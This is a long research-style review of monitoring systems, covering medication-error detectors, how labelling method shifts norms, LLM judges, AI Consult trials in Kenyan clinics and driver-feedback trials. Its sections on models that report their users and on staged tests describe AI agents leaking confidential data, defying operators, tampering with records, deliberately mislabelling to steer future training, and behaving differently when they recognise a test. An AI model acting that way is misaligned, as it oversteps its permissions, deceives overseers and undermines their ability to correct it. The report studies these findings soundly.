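Reviewers who look only at a system's alerts can work out what share of them are correct, but not recall, the share of all errors that the system finds. *Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies. For systems that learn without labelled examples of errors, often more than 75% of the alerts were correct, but the studies did not systematically evaluate recall.

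MedAware may miss most prescription errors. Leviatan, Oberman and colleagues (2020), in *Associations of physicians’ prescribing experience, work hours, and workload with prescription errors*, used its flags as a stand-in for errors in 1.65 million orders at Sheba. The software flagged 0.23% of them, while earlier research found errors in 2% to 14% of prescriptions. Even if every flag was right and the true error rate was only 2%, the software would have caught about one error in nine. The comparison is rough because the earlier studies counted errors differently and this one included only flags raised at the time of prescribing. But Leviatan and colleagues, whose work MedAware partly funded, also think 0.23% is probably an underestimate of the error rate.

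To measure a system's recall, someone has to judge the orders it did not flag. For *Pharmacists’ perceptions of a machine learning model* (2021), 25 pharmacists at CHU Sainte-Justine, a mother-and-child hospital in Montreal, did this by labelling 12,471 medication orders as typical or atypical. The researchers compared these labels with the output of a model that had learned from ten years of orders. The model flagged 26% of the orders that pharmacists called atypical, and pharmacists agreed with 35% of its flags. When it assessed a patient's whole list of drugs, its recall rose to 75% and pharmacists agreed with 49% of its flags. Nine of 15 pharmacists nevertheless preferred the flags on single orders, perhaps because a flag on a whole list does not show which drug is the problem.

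The study's figures suggest that pharmacists called only about 6% of orders atypical, so flags placed at random would have been right about 6% of the time. The 35% agreement rate is well above that, though below MedAware's 80%. The two rates are also hard to compare because the pharmacists judged whether an order was usual, not whether it was right.

Hybrid systems, which combine a learned model with written rules, have found a larger share of the orders that need correcting. According to Healthcare IT News' *Machine learning-based CDS can accurately intercept Rx errors, study finds*, one such system, Lumio Medication, caught 74% of the orders that required a pharmacist's intervention at one hospital. The researchers said none of the orders it missed was life-threatening.

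A Korean system did better still on a narrower task. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combined more than a thousand written rules with a model trained on 75,200 orders for anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. The model learned which orders pharmacists had stepped in to correct, so its norm came from expert judgements. Pharmacists at three hospitals then reviewed all 1,880 anticoagulant orders from the test periods, and the system had flagged all 120 that needed an intervention. This was partly because it flagged so many orders, between 19% and 32% depending on the hospital and period. The tests lasted only a few days at each hospital, and at least one of the researchers was affiliated with ZerOne AI, a company in Seoul.

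The Korean results also show how much the share of useful alerts depends on the definition of "useful". At the first hospital, pharmacists called 86% of the alerts useful, but only 14% required an intervention. An alert counted as useful if it led a pharmacist to examine the case closely and record a reason for leaving the order alone. At the second hospital, pharmacists with the same training and definition called only 26% useful. A hospital choosing between products can't learn much from a percentage of useful alerts unless it knows who judged the alerts and how.

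### Order checking by language models

Large language models can read clinical notes, so they should help in cases like that of the bleeding heart-surgery patient, whose notes the Pittsburgh system couldn't use. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested such models on 91 error scenarios based on 40 written cases from 16 specialties. The models could look up passages in reference documents before answering. A pharmacist working with a model got the best results, finding 61% of the errors, and 57% of the pair's flags were right. For errors that could cause serious harm, the pair was 1.5 times as accurate as a pharmacist alone.

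The researchers in this study knew the right answers in advance, so they could count the misses, as one can with an exam. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) cites a 2024 test in which the model GPT-4 correctly answered 153 of 192 prescription-review questions (80%) on a British prescribing assessment. Current models would very likely do better on both tests, so these scores are a poor guide to how well a system installed in a hospital today would perform.

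A written case contains the facts its author thought relevant, whereas a real record may omit them or bury them among hundreds of others. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) cites a systematic review of AI for medication safety that found only one study in a real clinical setting; the vast majority used invented cases or multiple-choice questions. The evidence for the older outlier detectors is stronger on this point because their reviewers used real patients' records.

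### Reviewers who share the norm

Reviewers often belong to the group whose habits the system has learned. At Sheba, the ward's own staff graded the alerts. In the Korean study, pharmacists judged an alert's relevance in light of their hospital's routine prescribing practices and local protocols, so they could judge an alert irrelevant simply because it challenged those practices.

Suppose a system flags a surgeon for leaving out a daily blood test that patients don't need but colleagues order out of habit. A panel of those colleagues would probably call the alert useful, but their approval would show only that they share the habit. Reviewers from a hospital that had dropped the test would probably reject the alert, so an outside panel would be an inexpensive way to check whether approval reflects a shared habit.

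Reviewers may also approve of almost any reasonable suggestion. The 2010 pilot guarded against this by mixing flagged cases with others and hiding which were which. In the 2013 study, every suggestion came from the model, so it is unknown how many random suggestions the doctors would have called useful. The closest available estimate is the 25% approval rate for the weakest alerts.

None of these reviews measured whether patients did better. *Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* estimated that MedAware's alerts might have prevented harm worth more than $60 per alert, based on what could have happened to the patients. Hêche and colleagues mention one deployment of a machine-learning system with reports of lower costs and shorter hospital stays, which is closer to the evidence a hospital would want.

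The Pittsburgh group's live trial, which is due to finish in June 2027 according to *Real-time NOMA Evaluation*, should fill part of the gap. Its main measure, according to its entry on the website Syfrah, is the share of alerts followed by a documented clinical action. The trial will also use the alerts that stay hidden to measure how often doctors correct an omission without help, which the Sheba study could not do. But study clinicians review about 30 alerts per intensive-care unit per day, and only about five reach the treating clinicians. The trial will therefore measure the effect of alerts that experts have already filtered, and a hospital that sent every alert directly to the treating clinicians could get a very different result.

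## Experiments on learning norms from human judgements and text

The clinicians in those reviews judged flags that a model had already raised. A system can also learn its norm from people's judgements, and what it learns then depends heavily on exactly what they are asked. A school that wants software to enforce a dress code could ask people whether each outfit breaks the code. It could instead ask only whether each outfit includes a short skirt, and let the software apply the code to their answers. Asking only for facts looks safer, and in theory both approaches should give the same result.

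In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether people judge an item differently when asked if it breaks a rule than when asked if it has the features the rule prohibits. They wrote four short sets of rules based on real ones and collected 2,000 photos or online comments for each set. An item broke the rules if it had any one of three features.

| Code | Features that break it | Extra violations from factual answers |
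|---|---|---|
| Dress code | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in flats | Large; badly groomed; looks aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, religion and the like; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

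The labellers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. One group never saw the code and only ticked which of the three features were present. The researchers counted any ticked feature as a violation. Another group read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their verdict. Twenty people in each group labelled every item.

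Factual answers produced more violations than verdicts did under all four codes. The two groups' answers differed significantly for 38% of the meals, and for 63% of the meals that labellers disagreed about most, but for only 3.5% of the comments. The researchers picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gap would probably be smaller for a random set of photos.

A third group answered the factual questions knowing their purpose, such as judging whether the clothes would suit an office or school. This tested whether the factual group had only lacked context, since "high skin exposure" could mean different things at a party and in an office. The third group's answers still differed from the verdicts under every code. Whether people gave their verdict before or after their reasons made no significant difference, nor did whether they were asked about breaking the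 code or complying with it.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge. A wrong verdict could harm someone, whereas a wrong factual answer only misdescribes a photo. The explanation is plausible, but Balagopalan told MIT News, in *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations*, that the team did not explicitly test why the gap arises.

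### How factual labels make a monitor harsher

Suppose a photo shows someone in a shirt with a small logo and a skirt that ends just above the knee. Of the people who answer only factual questions, 30% tick "text, graphics or images", 30% tick "short skirt" and 10% tick "high skin exposure". If these answers are independent of each other, the share of people who tick at least one feature is

1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9) = 56%

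The majority answer is therefore that the outfit breaks the code. People who know they are judging the wearer might be slightly more cautious, so that the three figures fall to 20%, 20% and 5%:

1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95) = 39%

Now the majority answer is that the outfit is fine. Slightly more caution about each feature changes that answer because an outfit can break the code in any of three ways. In the real experiment, people ticked 11 of the 12 features more often when they answered only factual questions.

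A model trained on the factual answers will flag this person. If the school tests the model against more factual answers, the model will look accurate, and the school will not discover that its staff would have allowed the outfit.

Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on either factual labels or verdicts and tested them against verdicts on new items. Under all four codes, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% random noise to the labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For comments, where the results were noisiest, switching to verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model.

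The school could raise the model's threshold until it flagged as many outfits as people would. That would correct the total, but the model would still flag some of the wrong people, because the gap between facts and verdicts is much larger for some items than for others.

### Expert judges and biased judges

Nobody seems to have published a replication of this experiment, with experts or other participants. The team told MIT News that they wanted to run a similar study with doctors or lawyers.

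Experts might show a smaller gap if they share precise definitions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 165 crowd workers, three trained coders and 13 language models on material from 14 political science papers. Recent models agreed with the trained coders much more than the crowd workers did, and clarifying a vague instruction reduced disagreement among people. But the study did not involve judging misconduct, and experts may also be more aware of how a verdict can harm someone. A pharmacist can call an order unusual without accusing anyone, whereas calling it an error criticises a colleague. The Montreal pharmacists labelled orders as typical or atypical, which is closer to a factual question. The Korean system learned from orders that pharmacists had stepped in to correct, so its labels were closer to verdicts.

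Collecting verdicts can bring in the judges' prejudices, but Balagopalan and colleagues argue that prejudice doesn't explain the gap, because the gap was largest for meals and dogs, where bias against protected groups is unlikely to matter. They add that factual data can be biased too. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend, learned from records of who was arrested again, which partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest.

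The reply shows that factual labels don't eliminate bias, but it doesn't show that verdicts are unbiased. The researchers had blurred the faces in the clothing photos, which removed one of the main things a prejudiced judge might react to. They propose collecting verdicts under conditions designed to limit bias, and acknowledge that this costs much more than using existing records. The labels for all 2,000 clothing photos cost them only about $5,100, though doctors' or lawyers' time would cost far more.

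### Language models as judges of conduct

A developer can also give a large language model a rule and a description of what someone did, then ask whether the person followed the rule. AI Consult checks clinicians' notes in this way.

Applying a rule sensibly requires attention to its purpose as well as its wording. A café's ban on dogs literally covers guide dogs, but many people would hesitate to call a guide dog's presence a violation. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that language models' verdicts, like people's, depended on both a rule's text and its purpose. The models' verdicts also shifted with the wording of their general instructions and the labels on the answer scale. The effects of text and purpose were still visible despite these shifts, but in a borderline case the shifts could decide whether a monitoring system flags someone.

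Model judges can also be stricter than people. *The Culture Within* (2026) asked two models and human annotators whether language models' replies fitted a documented norm of a particular country. Given the same information, the models and the annotators agreed about 86% of the time, but the annotators accepted 59% of the replies and the models only about 49%. Neither model accepted a reply that a person considered contrary to the norm. Models that judged human conduct the same way would miss few violations but raise many false alarms. Agreement can be much higher on simpler questions. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), a model and a human annotator agreed almost perfectly on whether a reply treated demographic groups equally, with a kappa of 0.98, compared with about 0.72 for the national norms.

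There is less evidence on how accuracy varies between cultures. Cheng and colleagues tested three models from 2024 and 2025 with 40 prompts for each norm. In the models' replies, the researchers found fewer violations of norms from countries such as the United States, Britain and Sweden than of norms from China or South Korea. A model that breaks a Korean norm in its replies may also be bad at detecting when a person breaks it, but the study didn't test that. Other language models judged the replies, and no human experts checked their verdicts, so some of the difference could come from the judging models' poor knowledge of Asian norms.

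A model's verdict can also depend on what it will be used for. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, gave model judges 18 transcripts in which an AI agent had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds. The judges had to say whether the agent had complied, and the correct answer was always no. When told that "non-compliant" examples would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of calls, compared with 3% when told that "compliant" examples would be used this way. A stricter definition of compliance greatly reduced the errors, though several Claude models then often declined to give a label.

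The effect was much weaker in models from other companies, but the researchers had chosen cases that Claude models tend to care about. The transcripts also showed the conduct of AI agents, so it is uncertain whether a model would protect a human employee in the same way. Anyone using a language model as a monitor could check for this effect by running the same cases with different descriptions of what happens to the people it flags.

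### Learning a group's norm from its penalties

The rules in these tests were either familiar or written in the prompt, whereas *NormGym* tests whether a model can learn a rule it has never seen. Its 50 rules are deliberately arbitrary, such as queueing in a zigzag or leaving only by a certain door, so that general knowledge helps little. The model controls a newcomer who spends 200 moves in a simulated café, shop or similar place with several other characters. A red X briefly marks anyone who breaks the hidden rule. The model must then complete errands in new situations without breaking the rule.

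Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55% of these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24%. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% when the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty was working out the rule. The human score was 88%, but this overstates how well a typical person did because it counts only the best performance among the roughly four people who attempted each rule.

The models' guesses about the rule improved most after the models themselves were penalised, less after another character was penalised, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. This is a bad sign for monitoring, because a monitor only watches others and is never penalised itself. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that characters must keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It then saw 173 moves break this supposed rule and go unpunished, but abandoned the idea only when one of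 its own moves was penalised. Cranefield and colleagues' Bayesian method would have rejected the idea after a few unpunished moves if it assumed that violations are nearly always punished.

Training raised the best result for a small model only from 0% to 14% on rules it had not trained on, and the model still learned almost nothing from the other characters' behaviour. Real workplaces would be even harder, because reprimands there are often private, delayed or inconsistent. A developer might do better to let ordinary software count the unpunished cases and use the language model only to suggest possible rules.

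### Models that report their users

Some language models have reported apparent wrongdoing by the people they work for without being asked to monitor anyone. An AI office assistant with access to email and files could therefore end up monitoring people even if neither the employer nor the staff intended it to.

In October 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, described tests in which models worked as agents in fictional organisations. Each model had a routine task, such as summarising documents, and evidence of wrongdoing was buried in the files. A second model scored how far the first went towards whistleblowing, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.8 and GPT-5 about 0.25. Scores generally fell most when the researchers removed the instructions that let the model act on its own, and GPT-5 then scored below 0.05. Scores also fell when the organisation's leaders were not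 involved in the wrongdoing.

Lynch and colleagues tested newer models in a fictional AI company that was about to publish a misleading safety result. The company's leaders reviewed the assistant's concerns and told it to drop the matter. Each of 13 models went through the scenario 20 times. Models sent confidential information outside the company in nine of the 260 runs, and no model did so in more than three. This count excludes cases where a model got a person to send the information. In one such case, Claude Opus 4.5 gave evidence to a hesitant junior employee and helped word a post to outside researchers. The rates can't show that newer models report less than those of 2025, because the scenarios and scoring were different.

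The same model may report a user in one run and help the same user in another. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company and wanted to hide from investors that he had paid himself $35,000. It tampered with the records for him in 13 of 20 runs. In another run, it passed the facts to a lawyer and then warned the investors after he told it to stop. The researchers give no rate for such reporting. Rivasseau and Fung (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, found that most of the 16 models they tested suppressed evidence of fraud and harm to protect a company's profits.

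In their published rules, OpenAI forbids its models from enforcing laws or morality, and Anthropic tells Claude to raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues instead that developers could probably train models to investigate suspicions and match their reports to the evidence.

Much of this disagreement depends on how often models would accuse innocent people, and the experiments provide little evidence about that because nearly all their scenarios contain real wrongdoing. Anthropic included some harmless cases, and models sometimes tried to report a company for putting sugar in candy or clean water into the ocean. Since few users are likely to be committing fraud, even a low rate of such mistakes could mean that most of the people a model reports are innocent.

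### What a staged test can measure

These experiments identify causes well because they change one thing and keep the rest the same. Lynch and colleagues changed only the sentence about how a label would be used, so the change in the labels must have come from that sentence. The evidence from the dress-code experiment is slightly weaker because workers on Mechanical Turk took whichever batch of tasks was open, so the researchers did not assign them to groups strictly at random. However, the researchers checked that demographic differences did not explain the gap.

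The rates are much harder to apply to real offices. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios in which models misbehaved. In *‘This is AI out of control’* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026), Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, says researchers can set up such scenarios "so that they have a particular outcome". Staged tests can also make models look better than they are. When Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its rate of blackmail in an older scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes changes that make staged scenarios more realistic, so that models are less likely to recognise them as tests.

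The labelling experiment had no consequences for anyone in the photos. In a real school, teachers might overrule a harsh dress-code monitor, or they might trust it and send more pupils home. Pupils might also stop wearing shirts with logos, even ones that no teacher would have objected to. Researchers would have to observe the system in a school to find out which of these happens.

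## Field trials with clinicians and drivers

Field trials compare people who see a monitor's flags in their ordinary work with people who don't. Two such comparisons have tested AI Consult, the language-model checker used in Kenyan clinics. Its owner, Penda Health, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training see most patients on their own. Trials with drivers have tested simpler flags, but they separate the effect of a warning from that of coaching or money.

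### How AI Consult works

Penda started with written rules, building decision trees for some common conditions into its electronic records in 2019 and 2020. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from about 40% to over 90% within a year, while other efforts to improve care were also under way. But the rules covered only a small part of what clinicians see. In 2024 Penda added a language model that clinicians could consult by pressing a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

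The version that Penda introduced in 2025 runs without the clinician pressing a button. Whenever a clinician fills in a field, such as the notes, diagnosis or drugs, and moves on, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The accompanying instructions include a summary of Kenyan guidelines, facts about Penda's clinics, and examples of what should count as green, yellow or red. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can click or ignore. Only red interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge a pop-up window but can then carry on without changing anything.

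OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult pointed out that the diagnosis didn't mention the anaemia, and the clinician added it.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

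The thresholds were harder to set. With no numerical score to adjust, Penda changed the wording and examples in the instructions. In early tests, GPT-4o gave too many red alerts for details missing from the patient's history. Korom and colleagues say that these details were not unreasonable to ask for, but that acting on every alert would have required too big a change in how Penda's clinicians documented visits. Penda therefore made the standard more lenient. It also dealt with alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which its clinics don't routinely take.

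These changes made the tool usable, but each one also moved its norm away from the guidelines and closer to what Penda's clinicians already did.

### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared visits to clinicians who had the tool with visits to those who didn't, 39,849 in all. The software ran silently for the clinicians without it, so the researchers could see the alerts those clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, graded the records of 5,666 visits.

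After a first month of adjustments, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study's figures imply that the share of visits in which the panel found a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%, or one fewer such visit in every 14.

The clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer alerts over time. The share of their visits in which the first output in any category was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% for clinicians without the tool. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared. The clinicians may also have learned what to write in a note to avoid an alert from GPT-4o. For example, a clinician who has always asked about allergies but never recorded the answer can avoid an alert by recording it.

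The panel's grades can't fully show which of these happened, because the doctors saw only the records. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters by the end versus 490 for the others. When the language model GPT-4.1 graded the visits instead, it found 22% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, while the doctors had found 13% fewer. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this larger effect may be an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it. The clinicians had spent weeks writing notes to satisfy one OpenAI model before another graded them.

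The doctors also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Random disagreement like this usually makes a real difference harder to detect rather than creating a false one, so it is a smaller problem than the reliance on notes. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### Patient outcomes in the 2026 trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether patients did better when clinical officers used AI Consult. They randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without it and enrolled patients from April to July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Six Kenyan family physicians, who didn't know which group a patient belonged to, then decided whether the treatment had failed. Failures included returning with unresolved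 symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or an unsuitable prescription.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician didn't. After statistical adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The results are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

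Two accounts of the same trial gave very different figures. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reported 2.2% compared with 2.0%. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant.

The most likely reason for the difference is that the two groups drew different proportions of their patients from each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group but only 8.6% of the control group. For the Pipeline clinic, the figures were 1.9% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, a group with more patients from those clinics will look worse.

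An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at clinic A | 18 of 600 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Failures at clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Failures at both clinics | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the total is higher with the tool because most of the patients treated with it were at clinic A. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis in the real trial largely removes the problem by allowing failure rates to differ between clinics and between clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues don't give failure rates for each clinic, though, and differences between clinicians could have had the same effect.

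The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it is weak evidence of a benefit. The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and a trial of that size would usually miss a reduction of a quarter. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

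The control group may also have benefited from the tool. Penda's earlier rollout ended four days before the trial began, so some control clinicians had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult. If they had learned from it, as the 2025 study suggests, the trial would underestimate its effect. Clinicians in the two groups also worked in the same buildings, so they could have picked up habits from each other.

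### Why better notes need not mean healthier patients

The records showed much clearer differences. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with AI Consult for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes.

Some of that improvement may exist only in the notes. The software allowed clinicians to copy parts of GPT-4o's suggestions into the record, so the reviewers may sometimes have been grading GPT-4o's text. If a clinician pastes in advice to come back if the fever lasts, the plan looks better even if nobody tells the patient. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups in specific decisions, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly for fever or starting treatment for high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement.

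Real improvements in care may have little effect on the failure rate. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, pointed out in the University of Birmingham's account that many people who visit a clinic have a condition that will clear up by itself.

Other benefits take longer than two weeks to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Without the alert, the boy's cold might well have cleared up within 14 days, and the visit could have counted as a success in the trial.

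Patients' reactions can also be misleading. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate drug sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they feel they need. If a clinician follows an alert and withholds an unnecessary antibiotic, a dissatisfied patient may therefore go to another clinic.

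### What clinicians did with red alerts

Agweyu and colleagues also had the physician panel review 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases (92%) and as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42 (4%). The clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, and the panel thought their response was justified in 284.

| What the clinician did | Alerts | Responses the panel thought justified |
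|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed part of it | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

These figures, which suggest that clinicians were nearly always wrong to depart from the advice, may overstate their errors, because the panel worked from records while the clinician had the patient in the room. The clinician might have known that the patient couldn't afford a test or that the clinic had run out of a drug. In the survey for the 2025 study, one clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections to patients who, according to the notes, were vomiting too much to keep tablets down. Others wanted the tool to take more account of locally available drugs.

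As in the hospital reviews, the result also depends on the standard used, because advice can be appropriate without being necessary. Njeri said the advice was helpful about half the time but seldom wrong, which is compatible with the panel's 92%.

GPT-4o was an old model by the time the trial appeared, and a newer one would probably give better advice. But raising the share of sound advice from 92% to 100% would make little difference if clinicians still followed only a fifth of red alerts in full. A newer model could help more by giving advice that clinicians find more useful, or by finding problems that GPT-4o missed, which wouldn't show up in a review of its alerts.

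### Warning lights and coaching for drivers

Penda's clinicians see a flag while they can still change the decision, but a driver who brakes too hard gets the warning afterwards. Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*, tested whether such late warnings work. They followed 315 vehicles for about two years at two American companies, one that delivers goods to convenience stores and one that services oil and gas sites.

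A sensor in each vehicle detected hard braking, swerving and similar movements, and a camera recorded the 15 seconds before and after each one. When drivers received feedback, a light near the mirror flashed yellow or red after a harsh movement. The device's manufacturer had set the thresholds, so this norm was closer to a written rule than a learned one.

Drivers in one group had the lights alone for one period, then the lights plus coaching. During the coaching period, supervisors were supposed to meet each week with any driver who had a serious incident on video and watch the clips together. A second group had these in the opposite order, and a control group had neither. The oil and gas company assigned its sites to these groups at random, but the delivery company did not, so the trial was only partly randomised.

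The manufacturer's staff reviewed one randomly chosen clip per vehicle per day. At the sites with feedback, the share of clips showing serious risky driving fell from 10.5% at the start to 7.5% with lights alone and 6.0% with lights and coaching. In the control group, which had no lights, it fell from 12.6% to 9.8%. Compared with the control group, lights alone had no statistically significant effect.

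Coaching did have an effect. Bell and colleagues report an adjusted odds ratio of 0.52 for coaching plus lights compared with the control group. The raw counts in their paper give an odds ratio of about 0.72, which is a much smaller effect, so the trial is better evidence that coaching helped than of how much it helped.

The comparison is a little unfair to the lights because serious incidents included using a handheld phone, which the sensor couldn't detect. Bell and colleagues suggest that the lights might have done better if the trial had counted only harsh movements. The sensor couldn't detect an unfastened seat belt either, but a supervisor could see it on the video. The share of clips with someone unbelted fell from 21% to 14% with coaching, while it rose from 31% to 40% in the control group.

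NIOSH, the US government institute that ran the trial, concludes that these devices can be effective when employers pair them with video-based coaching. But the researchers didn't know what supervisors said in the coaching sessions or whether drivers faced rewards or penalties, so some drivers may have improved because they feared for their jobs.

### Phone feedback and payments

Newer trials have used drivers' own phones to measure speed, braking and phone use. *The effect of telematic based feedback and financial incentives on driving behaviour*, an early trial of this kind, had 174 drivers, too few to detect modest changes in any one habit.

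Delgado, Ebert and colleagues tested feedback and money, separately and together, in a larger trial among an insurer's customers, reported in *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving*. Some drivers received a weekly message comparing their handheld phone use with other people's, which is a descriptive norm. Others could earn money at the end of the trial. Neither group significantly reduced its phone use. Drivers who received both cut theirs by 15%, or 38 seconds per hour of driving. When the same amount of money came in more frequent payments, framed as something drivers could lose, the reduction was 21%. Doubling the amount didn't reduce phone use any further.

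The evidence is too weak to conclude that feedback works only when money depends on it, because the groups that received feedback, money or both did not differ significantly from one another. Comparing each group with the control group is a less direct test of whether feedback and money work better together than alone.

In *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving*, Ebert, McDonald and colleagues (2025) imitated American insurers' programmes that set prices according to how people drive. They recruited 1,449 drivers through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. For 12 weeks, drivers in three groups received weekly text messages with scores out of 100 for speeding, braking, acceleration or phone use, and could earn up to $100 for driving safely. The control group had the same phone app but received no scores.

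Compared with the control group, the three feedback groups reduced speeding by 11% to 13%, hard braking by 16% to 21%, and rapid acceleration by 16% to 25%. The reductions were similar whether drivers worked on every habit at once, on one the researchers assigned, or on one they chose. Drivers in the control group knew that the app was recording them, so these reductions go beyond any effect of being watched. But every driver who received feedback could also earn money, so the trial can't isolate the effect of feedback.

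Handheld phone use did not fall. The scoring system gave drivers a score of 90 or more if they handled their phones for less than about three minutes per hour, or 5% of the time. The average at the start was 6.3%. In ScienceBlog's *Car Insurance Apps That Monitor Driving Cut Speeding by 13%*, Ebert said "the average should have been a 'C,'" but the average driver had in effect received an "A" and probably ignored the problem.

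A lenient threshold can therefore let bad conduct pass, and people may also take a good score as evidence that they have nothing to improve. The same could happen at Penda, where a clinician who sees a green tick may assume that the notes are good enough, even if Penda has relaxed the standard to avoid too many alerts.

### What makes people act on a flag

In both settings, people responded more when the flag had some consequence beyond the warning itself. At first, Penda's clinicians largely ignored red alerts, leaving one unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool and coach others. It also told each clinician how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% for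 clinicians without the tool.

The tool's measured benefit grew at the same time. Clinicians with AI Consult made only 4% fewer treatment errors in the first month, a difference that could have been due to chance, and 13% fewer in the following weeks. The increase can't be attributed to coaching alone, because Penda also spent that first month making the software faster and improving its instructions. The trucking trial is better evidence for coaching because it compared lights with and without it. In the 2026 trial of AI Consult, by contrast, the researchers added no incentives to use the tool.

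With coaching, the clinician is no longer the only person who sees a red alert. The alert is still advice, but if it is left unresolved, it also counts towards a ranking and becomes a mark on the clinician's record. Penda presented the rankings as encouragement, and clinicians were often surprised by their position. Still, the rankings give clinicians a reason to comply with alerts they disagree with. The fall in unresolved alerts could include cases where the clinician was right but gave in, and those would be counted as successes.

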